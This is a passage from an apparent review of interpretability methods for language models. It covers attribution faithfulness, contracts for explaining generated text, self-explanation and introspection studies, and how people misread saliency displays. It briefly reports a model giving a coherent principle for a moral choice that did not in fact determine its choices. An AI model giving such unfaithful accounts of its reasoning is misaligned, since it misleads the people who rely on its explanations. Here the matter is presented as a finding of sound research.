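Researchers can also compare attribution scores with the effects of changing the model's internal state. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, using features inside GPT-2 instead of input words. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits a model's internal representation into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then trained a probe to tell positive from negative film reviews using 116 of these features.

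One study used SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input to measure how much each feature contributed to a probe's output. It then changed the features inside GPT-2, one at a time, and recorded the effect on the model's score for "wonderful" minus its score for "awful".

The methods' rankings correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. When the researchers also accounted for the direction of the effects, the correlations were between −0.16 and −0.03, and none differed significantly from zero.

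Methods can agree for purely mathematical reasons. Xie and Al-Moubayed also used a simpler, linear probe, for which all three methods reduce to the same formula: the feature's weight multiplied by its distance from its average. The methods therefore agree perfectly on that probe, whether or not GPT-2 uses the feature.

These results are good evidence that agreement between methods doesn't establish faithfulness. They are weaker evidence against the methods, because the scores explain the probe, not GPT-2, which is what the interventions test. Like any probe, this one may use information that GPT-2 doesn't use, so a score could be faithful to the probe and still fail to predict the effects of changing GPT-2. The experiment also covers only one small model, one layer and one task.

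In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences and checked whether the methods could identify the features whose activity had changed. When they added a clause that expressed a sentiment, SHAP scored 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they removed the only sentiment word, it scored 0.52, although GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction in 77% of these cases. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that removing a word changes many features slightly, so that no single change is large enough to detect.

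The same approach could test subject-verb agreement. If several explanation methods rated a feature that seems to represent plural subjects highly, researchers could change that feature and measure how much the difference between GPT-2's scores for "are" and "is" changes. The ratings would help them choose which feature to test, but only the measured effect would show whether GPT-2 uses it to choose the verb.

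## What changes when the model generates text?

Most of the tests so far explain a single prediction, such as a label or the next verb. A model that writes an answer makes a new prediction for every token, and each one depends on the tokens it has already written. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of these steps:

*P*(*y* | *x*) = Π *P*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

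Each generated word is an output at one step and an input at the next. Attribution methods designed for classifiers assume one output and a separate set of inputs. To use them on generated text, a researcher has to choose which prediction to explain and whether to score the model's own words as inputs.

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) uses a translation to illustrate the choice of which words can receive a score. A user asks for "The dog is black" in French, and the model writes "Le chien est noir". If every earlier word can receive a score, most of the credit for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", because those words help to predict what comes next. If only the prompt can receive a score, "black" gets the highest one. Both results can be correct, because the first covers the influence of all the earlier words and the second covers only that of the prompt.

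### The attribution contract

Nguyen argues that attribution scores for generated text have no definite meaning until the researcher has specified five things, which together form an attribution contract:

- Score: the number to explain, such as a logit or a probability.
- Conditioning: what stays fixed. A fixed word remains in the input, but the method never removes or alters it.
- Output: the token, passage or whole answer to explain.
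- Process: how the model generates text. Most models write from left to right, while a masked diffusion model starts with hidden positions and fills them in over many steps.
- Eligible features: the words, or other parts of the process, that can receive a score.

Some of these choices also arise with classifiers, but a generated word such as "chien" can be explained, kept fixed or given credit.

Nguyen uses the term self-attribution fallacy for treating scores on the model's own words as evidence about the prompt. Suppose a model summarizes a document and invents a fact. A researcher scores all the earlier words and finds that most of the credit for the invented word goes to the summary so far. The preceding words usually help to predict the next one, whatever the source of the error, so this result doesn't show that the document played no part. To find out whether a sentence in the document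 contributed, the researcher should keep the summary fixed and score only the document.

Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to a model's short answers to 120 factual questions. The words the model had already written received 29% of the total absolute attribution score, the question received 25%, and the general instructions before the question received 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting markers, especially the one that opens the text.

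When Nguyen kept the generated words fixed and scored only the prompt, the ranking of the prompt words changed too. It correlated with the earlier ranking at 0.63, and the two rankings shared on average 56% of their top five words. Changing only the score had a similar effect. Rankings based on the logit and the log-probability of the same token correlated at 0.57, because the log-probability also depends on the logits of all the other tokens in the vocabulary.

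### When the scores don't add up

A second experiment tests whether the scores from Integrated Gradients are complete, meaning that they add up to the change in output. Nguyen's main model, OLMoE-1B-7B, is a mixture-of-experts network, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. As the method moves from the baseline to the real input, the router may switch experts, and the output may jump.

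A gradient can't capture such a jump. Suppose the output is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second half. The gradient is zero in both halves, so the scores add up to 0 even though the output rose by 1.

Nguyen compared the usual procedure with one that kept the experts chosen for the real input along the whole path. With the usual procedure, the median gap between the scores and the change in output was 56% of that change with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. With the experts fixed, it was 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200. Fixing the experts removes much of the error, but the scores then describe a network whose choice of experts no longer depends on the input.

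On the masked diffusion model Steerling-8B, the gap mostly shrank as Nguyen added steps, reaching 13% with 2,048 steps. The order in which this model fills in words stays fixed during the attribution, which may explain the difference. The two models also differ in size, design and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

Incomplete scores can still rank words usefully. On the mixture-of-experts model, removing words in order of their scores beat random orders for 91% of the predicted tokens, and the size of the completeness gap was only weakly related to how well the ranking performed. But the gap makes the rank correlations above less certain, because some of the reordering could be numerical error. Comparing two runs with the same contract but different numbers of steps would show how much of it is.

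### A pronoun with half its antecedent in the prompt

The choice of contract affects linguistic questions such as coreference. Suppose the prompt is "Maria is planning a trip. Continue the story." The model writes "Her brother Tom offered to drive. They", and we want to explain "They". The pronoun refers to Maria, who is in the prompt, and to Tom, whom the model introduced.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a way to trace influence through the words a model generates. They first score how much each earlier word influences each generated word, set negative scores to zero, and scale the rest so that they sum to 1. The table gives invented values for our example and leaves out the less important generated words.

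| Generated word | "Maria" | "trip" | Other prompt words | "Her" | "Tom" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Her" | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | – | – |
| "Tom" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | – |
| "They" | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The total influence of a prompt word *p* on a generated word *t* is its direct influence plus whatever passes through the generated words *g* in between:

*T*(*p*, *t*) = *w*(*p*, *t*) + Σ *w*(*g*, *t*) × *T*(*p*, *g*)

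Here *w* is a value from the table. The total influence of "Maria" is 0.9 on "Her" and 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.48 on "Tom". Its total influence on "They" is 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.62, about three times its direct influence.

A researcher could now report several different results:

- With all earlier words eligible, "Tom" gets 0.5 and "Maria" 0.2, so both halves of the antecedent appear.
- With only the prompt eligible and the generated words fixed, "Maria" gets most of the credit and "Tom" can't appear at all. A reader might wrongly conclude that the model took "They" to mean Maria alone.
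- With credit traced back to the prompt, "Maria" gets 0.62 and "trip" gets 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. "They" doesn't refer to the trip, but the trip helped to bring a driver into the story.

For a study of coreference, it is best to let all earlier words receive credit. Tracing credit back to the prompt helps explain how the story came to contain "They", which is a separate question from what "They" refers to.

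Even then, a low score for "Maria" would be hard to interpret. If we delete her name and keep the generated words fixed, "Her" still indicates that the story is about a woman, so the output may barely change. If we let the model write a new continuation instead, Tom may never appear, and there may be no "They" to explain. The scores also depend on the foil, the word we compare with "They". "Tom" should be decisive when the foil is "She", and "Maria" when it is "He".

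### Does tracing credit help?

Walker and Ewetz tested their method on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, they added irrelevant sentences to arithmetic questions and counted how many of the necessary sentences received a roughly equal share of the credit. Tracing raised this count in 17 of 20 comparisons. Tracing also improved the results of a deletion test, which removes the highest-scoring prompt sentences first, in all 80 comparisons reported for three datasets, by 11 to 16% on average.

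The improvement is consistent, but the method discards negative scores, so it could not show that "cabinet" counts against "are" in "The keys to the cabinet". Walker and Ewetz found that keeping negative scores made the traced totals unstable. The scores always sum to 1, so some words receive credit even when no word had much effect.

*Tokengeist* (2026) traces credit through the earlier turns of a conversation. On one set of conversations, this raised the share of true sources found from 18% to 87%, averaged over four models and two scoring methods. But tracing also raised the share from 40% to 77% for a method that only measures text similarity and uses nothing from inside the model. A high share therefore shows that a method found where the information came from, but not that the model used it.

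Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, keep negative scores by asking a narrower question. They fix the model's response and measure how much its log-probability changes when a neutral token replaces selected prompt words:

Δ*F* = log *P*(response | original prompt) − log *P*(response | masked prompt)

The method divides this difference among the masked words, so their scores add up exactly to the difference. When two quantities inside the network change together, it splits their joint effect equally, much as the Shapley calculation does for two words. In a deletion test on Qwen3-8B, it outperformed the other six methods on 10 of 13 tasks. In the story about Maria, however, "Tom" would still get no score, because the method keeps the response fixed and scores only prompt words.

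### Asking the model why

A user can also ask the model to explain its answer. If it wrote "The keys to the cabinet are", it may answer that the subject is "keys", which is plural. This is correct about the grammar, but it doesn't show how the model chose the verb. The explanation is new text, which a model can generate from the sentence and its general knowledge of grammar. A model that had matched the verb to the first noun could give the same explanation, and so could one that had never completed the sentence.

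*Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) points out that children use language well before they can judge sentences explicitly. The commentary leaves open whether the ability to make such judgements has any causal role in how a language model uses language.

Asking a model to explain its answer can also change that answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that such requests can affect the accuracy of the model's predictions, and that the same prompt can produce different answers and explanations on different runs. A researcher should therefore record the answer before asking for the reason, and repeat the procedure several times.

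### Do models have special access to their own grammar?

A model's explanation would deserve more trust if the model could consult its own internal state, which researchers call privileged access. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this on 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They used 1,048 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, most of them from BLiMP, and measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities that the model gives to the sentences themselves:

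Δ*Direct* = log *P*(sentence 1) − log *P*(sentence 2)

The other measure, Δ*Meta*, comes from asking the model about the sentences, for example which one is better English. It compares the log-probabilities of the possible replies, "1" and "2". Song and colleagues used eight such prompts and, where a prompt showed both sentences, averaged over both orders of the sentences.

All the models did better than chance on both measures, but the measures often disagreed. Cohen's κ between them was about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A model could thus do well both at judging grammar when asked and at preferring grammatical sentences, yet get different items wrong on each.

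Song and colleagues then asked whether a model's judgements predicted its own probabilities better than they predicted other models' probabilities. A model's judgements will also predict the probabilities of a near-copy, so the comparison has to account for how similar the models are. The researchers therefore included versions of OLMo that differed only in their random starting points. For this analysis, they kept the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed.

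The correlation between judgements and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. After controlling for similarity, the correlation was about 0.05 higher when they came from two different models, whether or not those belonged to the same family, than when they came from the same one. If models had privileged access, the correlation would have been higher within the same model. In a second experiment, on choosing the better of two next words, a model's own probabilities again predicted its answers no better than another model's did.

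This is good evidence against privileged access in these models, with two qualifications. First, the low correlations come from disputed sentences, and would probably be higher for ordinary ones. Second, the test treats sentence probability as the true measure of a model's grammatical knowledge. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) defends this assumption for pairs of sentences that closely match in meaning. But *FreqBLiMP* (2026) found that training models to follow instructions made sentence probabilities a less accurate guide to grammaticality, and that prompted judgements could reveal knowledge the probabilities missed. For such models, some of the disagreement between the two measures may come from errors in the probabilities.

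Song and colleagues also didn't ask the models to explain their verdicts. If a model's verdict on a sentence doesn't reflect its own probabilities, there is little reason to assume that its explanation would, but their experiment didn't test this directly.

### Other tests of privileged access

*Looking Inward* (2024) reported that models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same facts. The advantage did not extend to predicting whether a hint would sway their answers. Song and colleagues suggest that similarity between models may explain the advantage, because the study did not compare near-identical models. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better because they draw on their own learned abstractions, but does not treat this as evidence that they are aware of how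 they process information.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found another problem with positive results. In some earlier experiments, models were given examples labelled according to their own internal states and then predicted the labels for new examples. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers using only the embeddings of the input words, and these matched or outperformed the models. In one experiment on conflicts between remembered and supplied facts, Gemma 3 27B had predicted one set of labels with 48% accuracy, while the classifier reached 57%. The models could therefore have succeeded without using information about their internal states.

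The same problem affects any explanation that cites a grammatical rule. An explanation would be more informative if it correctly identified an unexpected cause of the model's mistake, such as making the verb agree with the nearest noun.

### Can self-explanations still be useful?

An explanation can help to predict a model's behaviour even if the model has no privileged access. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. As in Hong and Roth's study, other models then predicted its answer to a similar question with and without the explanation. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

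gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 9 of the 30 missing percentage points, or 30%. The models' gains ranged from 11 to 37%. But for the individual models Mayne and colleagues list, about 6 to 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, it chose to swerve. The principle was coherent and fitted the first answer, but it did not determine the model's choices.

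A model's own explanations also produced gains 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points larger than those from explanations by other models that had given the same answer. Mayne and colleagues interpret this as privileged access. However, the other explanations came only from different model families, so the comparison doesn't rule out the similarity effect that Song and colleagues describe. Most of the models could also draw on their written reasoning. The Gemma models, which had none, still showed an advantage, but it was the smallest.

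*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on causes of their behaviour that had been found by experiment. In one case, a model misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed two misleading parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error once in 30 attempts. They trained models on many such results to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour, and the models improved substantially, including on new kinds of prompts. But when they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about each other, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model did. The training therefore seems to have taught general facts about how the models behave.

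Training models to write open-ended explanations was less successful. These helped weak models predict the results of edits but misled strong ones, because the explanations often contained specific predictions that were wrong. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, instead trained models on one-word explanations chosen by an attribution method. Faithfulness improved on all three classification tasks, with signs of improvement on unseen tasks. However, a model trained this way could also learn the attribution method's mistakes.

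None of these studies of prediction concerns grammar. For grammar, written explanations can name a relation between words, which word scores cannot do. In the story about Maria, the model might explain that "They" means Maria and Tom because Tom is going with her. Scores of 0.2 for "Maria" and 0.5 for "Tom" don't express this. The explanation also implies that "She" should have become more likely and "They" less likely if the model's first sentence had been "Her brother Tom refused to come". A researcher can test this by making that edit and comparing the probabilities, and the result will be informative even if the model had no insight into its own choice.

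## Do people draw the right conclusions from explanations?

Readers have to interpret attribution scores themselves, because the scores don't come with a description of what the model did. If a display colours "he" and "Leo Strauss" dark red in the passage about Strauss, a researcher may conclude that the model resolved the pronoun. But even faithful scores show only that the answer depended on those words, so the researcher has assumed the link between them.

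*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) uses research on how people explain behaviour to analyse how they interpret AI explanations. People want to know what influenced an actor, how the actor represented it, and what would have happened otherwise. Attribution scores mainly show what influenced the model, and readers tend to guess the rest. If "Mexican" gets a high score in "Best Mexican I've ever had!", one reader may think the model responded to a country and another that it responded to a type of food, so they would expect different edits to change the prediction.

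In one of Jacovi and colleagues' examples, a reader may take a high score for a pronoun to mean that the model used the pronoun as a sign of gender, when the model actually used the noun the pronoun refers to. A researcher studying coreference is more likely to assume that the model used the noun when it actually used the pronoun as a sign of gender.

Even highlights that are faithful by design can mislead. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* examines models that first select some words and then predict a label from those words alone. The first step could determine the label and encode it in the positions of the words, for example by selecting early words for one label and late words for the other. Readers would not notice such a code, because they will assume that the meaning of the selected words led to the label. A separate network that saw only the positions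 recovered the decisions of two such models on film reviews in 54% and 69% of cases, where chance is 50%. This doesn't prove that the models used a code.

### Misreading the colours

Readers can also misjudge the scores themselves. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from English reviews, with each word's score represented by the intensity of the red behind it. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The scores were random, so if a word's other properties consistently affected the ratings, that effect had to come from the readers.

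Colour had by far the largest effect on the 7,500 ratings, with an *F* statistic of 729, compared with 4.2 for word length. (*F* measures how clearly a factor stands out from noise, so it is only a rough guide to effect size.) Length still had a statistically significant effect, with ratings rising up to about eight letters and then falling. Words in longer sentences got lower ratings, and words with a strongly positive or negative meaning got higher ones. The last result suggests that participants partly rated what would have mattered to them. One participant gave a red full stop a 3 because they couldn't see why it would be important.

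Schuff and colleagues repeated the study twice, first with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, then with 60 new participants and real Integrated Gradients scores for English reviews. Word length was the only irrelevant property that had a significant effect in all three studies. In the German study, a word's grammatical role also affected its rating.

These effects matter for grammar and reference because the decisive words are often short. If "keys" and "cabinet" had the same colour, readers would probably rate "cabinet" as more important because it is longer. They might also underrate "he" relative to "Strauss". The bias is small compared with the effect of colour, so it is most likely to change a conclusion when two scores are close.

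Neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, collected ratings of word importance for 150 Wikipedia sentences from 64 participants who saw random scores and 36 who saw SHAP scores. With random scores, if a word had a moderate score and formed a familiar phrase with the word on its left, as in "New York", its rating moved towards the left word's score. If the neighbouring words were unrelated, the rating moved away from the neighbour's score, so a word seemed less important next to one with a higher score, shown by darker shading.

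The evidence for these neighbour effects is weaker than the evidence for word length. With random scores, the *F* statistics for neighbours were at most 1.5, compared with 581 for colour and 16 for word length. Two of the three significant results were close to the 5% threshold. With SHAP scores, the influence within phrases came from the word on the right. Jacovi and colleagues describe their study as a proof that such effects exist, but it doesn't provide a reliable rule for correcting them.

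### Changing the display

Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies in their third study, in which each participant saw 50 sentences in each of three displays. One remedy replaced the colours with a bar above each word, and the effect of word length disappeared. All the bars had the same width and the same 0-to-1 scale, so a longer word no longer had a larger coloured area.

The other remedy kept the colours but adjusted them, using the first study's data to predict which words readers would overrate or underrate. This stopped ratings from drifting during the experiment, but it replaced the word-length bias with a different one that was just as strong. Neither display removed most of the other biases, and readers still judged a word partly by how its score ranked within the sentence. Bars are therefore the better choice for comparing "keys" with "cabinet", and it would be sensible to print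 the numbers beside them.

Another option is to score longer units. Treating "Leo Strauss" as one unit would prevent one half of the name from affecting how readers see the other. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets users decide which words to group before it computes the scores. Participants in a user study rated these explanations as more useful than those from two automatic methods. But the ratings don't show whether participants understood the model better. Users who choose the groups can also build in their own expectations, for example by grouping a pronoun with its antecedent.

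### Accepting random highlights

Readers may find an explanation convincing even when it has nothing to do with the model. In *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments*, Rahimi and Jain (2022) showed 56 participants ten reviews that a RoBERTa model had classified as positive or negative. They highlighted the five words with the highest gradient scores in five of the reviews, and random words from outside the top five in the rest. Participants judged whether the highlighted words strongly suggested the model's label.

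On average, participants accepted 4.02 of the five real explanations (80%) but rejected only 2.41 of the five random ones, which means they accepted about 52% of the random highlights. Their overall score was 6.43 out of 10, and accepting everything would have scored 5. Rahimi and Jain suspect that people invent links between the highlighted words and the label.

Participants may have accepted the random highlights for other reasons. A random selection of words from an angry review may well include one that suggests anger, so accepting the selection would be reasonable. The model's labels were also probably correct, so participants may have been agreeing with the label and paying little attention to the highlights. Still, the study shows that a reader's approval is weak evidence that a highlight came from the model.

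### Belief bias

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. People are more likely to reject "All birds are animals, and no animals can fly, so no birds can fly" than the same argument about cats, although both are logically valid. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) tested whether this tendency affects how people use attribution scores.

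The first experiment used two of their three BERT-based models. The good one had learned to answer SQuAD questions, and the weak one to select the first occurrence of the question's last word in the passage. The 123 participants read questions and passages and predicted which words the model would select. They saw the model's answer after each prediction, so they had a chance to discover the rule. Some participants also saw the ten tokens with the highest attribution scores. The table shows how often participants' predictions matched the model's answer and how often they matched the correct answer. "Misleading" means that the passage included a sentence meant to distract the model.

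| Model and passages | Model's answer: no scores | Integrated Gradients | Plain gradients | Correct answer: no scores | Integrated Gradients | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, ordinary | 16% | 58% | 69% | 48% | 22% | 6% |
| Weak, misleading | 12% | 63% | 72% | 34% | 18% | 15% |
| Good, ordinary | 45% | 84% | 79% | 46% | 88% | 81% |
| Good, misleading | 38% | 52% | 49% | 48% | 35% | 60% |

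Without scores, participants predicted the weak model's answer only 16% of the time on ordinary passages. The model answered about 15% of the questions correctly, so participants would have done about as well by always predicting the correct answer. They evidently kept predicting sensible answers despite the feedback.

The scores helped a lot, but they may have done so by revealing the model's answer. The highlighted tokens were those that most affected where that answer started and ended, and they could include the answer itself. Participants could then choose from the highlighted words without understanding the rule. A stricter test would be to remove the highlights and see whether participants could still predict the model's answers.

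The results also show why researchers should include a weak model. On ordinary passages, Integrated Gradients helped more with the good model, and plain gradients helped more with the weak one. A study of the good model alone would have favoured Integrated Gradients, partly because participants could rely on their own reading of the passage.

In the second experiment, 48 participants compared highlights from two models and chose the one likely to perform better. They chose the good model over the weak one 95% of the time with Integrated Gradients and 89% of the time with plain gradients. When the alternative was the third model, whose F1 score was about 20 points below the good model's, they chose correctly 85% of the time with plain gradients and 52% of the time with Integrated Gradients, which is close to chance. In half of their comments on Integrated Gradients in this comparison, participants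 complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant. González and colleagues point out that the highlights may still have been faithful to the models, and that experts might have made better use of them.

### Why a matching highlight is so persuasive

In an agreement test, the researcher knows in advance that the verb should depend on "keys", whereas several words in a film review could reasonably explain a positive label. If "keys" is the darkest word, the researcher may easily take this as confirmation that the model used the grammar. None of these studies tested linguists or examples of this kind, but participants' beliefs affected their judgements even in simpler tasks.

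How much a match should count depends on how likely it was without the skill:

odds after = odds before × *P*(match | skill) / *P*(match | shortcut)

Suppose a researcher thinks a model is equally likely to have resolved "he" in the Strauss passage or to have taken the place name nearest to "born". The explanation method highlights "he" in 80% of cases if the model resolved the pronoun, and in 60% if it used the shortcut, because the method tends to highlight words next to "born". These figures are invented. A highlight on "he" should then raise the probability that the model has the skill from 50% to only 57%, while a missing highlight should lower it to 33%, so the missing highlight is stronger evidence. In practice, a researcher who expects the skill may accept a highlight as confirmation but attribute a missing one to a flaw in the method.

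Writing down predictions before looking at the scores makes this harder. The prediction should name the words to compare, the result that would count against the skill, and the result a likely shortcut would produce. If the skill and the shortcut would produce the same highlight, the example can't distinguish between them. Ray Choudhury and colleagues did part of this by choosing their groups of words by rule and comparing the scores with a statistical test. The length or colour of a word on the screen doesn't affect their procedure, but they didn't specify what a shortcut would have produced.

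A researcher who reads the displays by eye can add a control like Rahimi and Jain's, in which a colleague shuffles the scores within some of the sentences without revealing which ones. If the researcher sees signs of the skill about as often in the shuffled displays as in the real ones, the judgements are not evidence about the model.

### Can readers predict what the model will do?

Simulation tests measure whether an explanation helps people predict a model's outputs, rather than whether it looks right to them. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) collected more than 2,100 such predictions from 32 students. In one version of the test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, predicted its outputs for new inputs, studied the same 16 examples with explanations, and then predicted again. The new inputs came without explanations, since these could have given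 away the answers. Hase and Bansal also balanced the examples between the model's correct and incorrect outputs, so participants couldn't succeed by giving the true label.

In the other version, participants predicted how the model would respond to an edited input. Across both versions, their average accuracy on film reviews was 62.7% before they saw any explanations. LIME raised it by 1.0 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval of about −9 to +11. None of the five methods significantly changed accuracy on the reviews, but the intervals were wide enough that the study could have missed a useful gain. On a table of personal data such as age and occupation, LIME raised accuracy by a statistically significant 11.3 points. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped.

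A bad explanation may be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a test with image classifiers in which some participants saw maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of the picture regardless of the classifier. These participants predicted the classifier's behavior less accurately than those who saw no explanation. Random or biased word scores might have the same effect.

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) notes that many earlier simulation studies had negative results, and proposes letting participants edit the text and watch the prediction and the explanation change. This lets them check their guesses about the model. For example, someone who thinks the model resolved "he" could edit the text so that "he" refers to someone else, and see whether the answer changes to match.

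Explanations can make people much more confident in their predictions about a model but only slightly more accurate. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave 28 participants GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions and asked them to predict its answers to altered versions of those questions. The explanations were GPT-4's own written reasons, not attribution scores. With them, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Participants sometimes abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

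Explanations helped language models much more than people on the same kind of test, raising the accuracy of a weaker model by about 30 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can bypass the explanations in these tests. They are therefore a poor substitute for people in studies of how people read explanations.

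Rewriting scores as fluent sentences doesn't solve the problem either. In their later study with GPT-5-mini as the predictor, Hong and Roth had another model turn the highest-scoring evidence into a natural sentence. This raised the share of exactly correct predictions by only 1.7 to 2.4 percentage points, much less than a fixed template that quoted the passage's highest-scoring sentence did.

A simulation test for agreement could combine the best features of these designs. Participants would study attribution scores for sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are", then predict the model's verb in new sentences shown without scores. The researchers would choose the new sentences so that the model gets half of them wrong. Participants who relied only on their knowledge of grammar would be right half the time, and would have to learn something about the model to do better.

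## What further evidence turns explained examples into a claim about a skill?

A faithful explanation of one prediction, correctly understood, can show, for example, that a model's choice of "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" depended on "keys". The claim that the model has learned subject-verb agreement goes further in three ways, and each needs its own evidence. It covers many sentences instead of one, and it includes kinds of sentence the model has not seen before. It also often credits the skill to pre-training, even when the researcher explained a prediction by a fine-tuned copy of the model.

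### From one sentence to many

Averaging the explanation scores from many predictions may give a result that describes none of them. Suppose a plural subject always raises a model's score for "are" relative to "is" by 3, and a singular subject always lowers it by 3. In a test set with equal numbers of both, the subject's average score is 0, although every choice depended on it. Averaging the absolute values gives 3, but it would also give 3 if the effects were reversed and the model always chose the wrong verb form.

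An average can also hide where a rule breaks down. A model might follow the subject in sentences of up to ten words and the nearest noun in longer ones. If 80% of the test sentences are short, the subject will get the highest score at least 80% of the time. A model that always follows the subject could produce the same figure if the explanation method is slightly noisy. Reporting the results by sentence length would distinguish the two models, but only if the researcher thought of length. Average test accuracy can hide failures in the same way. Kulmizev and Nivre describe parsers with respectable overall scores that had close to zero accuracy on some constructions that link distant words.

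Even a careful breakdown covers only the forms in the test set. For example, explanations of the reading models' answers to the familiar questions could all have been faithful without showing that the models would lose accuracy on comparison words absent from their training data.

### What did pre-training supply?

Fine-tuning can hide a skill that the pre-trained model has. Kulmizev and Nivre review experiments in which BERT, fine-tuned on standard language-understanding tasks, kept 70–90% of its performance when researchers shuffled, sorted, duplicated or dropped words in the test inputs. In another experiment, RoBERTa pre-trained on sentences with scrambled word order and then fine-tuned on normal text did almost as well on such tasks as RoBERTa pre-trained on normal text. But the same kind of scrambling greatly weakened the models' preference for correct verb forms. So these tasks barely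 require the grammar that normal pre-training supplies, and explanations of a model fine-tuned for them might never show the model using that grammar.

Fine-tuning can also add a skill the model didn't have before. Kulmizev and Nivre separate three questions that researchers often treat as one: whether a model does learn some aspect of syntax from given data and a given task, whether it can learn it, and whether it needs to learn it to do the task well. One early study got good results from LSTMs trained on sentences labelled for agreement, but mostly poor results from LSTMs trained on unlabelled text. This showed that an LSTM can learn agreement, but left open whether it can do so from plain text. A later study found that it can.

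One compromise is to fine-tune as little as possible. Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, computed Shapley values for the 144 attention heads of BERT and RoBERTa on a task of choosing the grammatical sentence. They left the original weights unchanged and trained only a small adapter and a classifier, arguing that an adapter emphasises information the model already has. However, they trained the adapter on 53,600 sentence pairs, 800 from each of 67 sentence patterns, which may be enough to teach some grammar. Training the same adapter on a model with random weights would show how much grammar it learns from those pairs alone.

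Kulmizev and Nivre ask how explanations of one kind of behaviour can help us understand another that nobody observed. Usually the simplest answer is to observe the other behaviour too. If the claim is about pre-training, the researcher should test the pre-trained model on word prediction, the task it was trained on.

### A limit on what scores can predict

A claim about a skill implies predictions about changed inputs. If a model matches verbs to subjects, changing the subject from "keys" to "key" should change its verb. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that Integrated Gradients and SHAP, two of the most popular attribution methods, can fail to support such predictions at all. Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline.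 It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

A model with a single numerical feature shows the problem. By completeness, the feature's score must be *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), where the baseline *x*′ is 0 and the actual input *x* is 1. One model outputs *x*, so it rises steadily. Another rises from 0 to 1.5 at *x* = 0.5, then falls to 1 at *x* = 1. Both give the feature a score of 1. If we increase the input to 1.1, the first model's output rises to 1.1 and the second's falls to 0.9. We can't tell from the score whether the output will rise or fall, because the score depends only on the outputs at the two endpoints. By linearity, the same is true of any model that adds terms for other features to this one.

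The general theorem concerns a user who wants to distinguish two behaviours, such as rising and falling, when one feature changes by up to some amount δ. It makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range from −δ to +δ around it. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that show either behaviour within that range and continue outside it in two linear pieces. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. Then for any rule that decides from the attribution scores,

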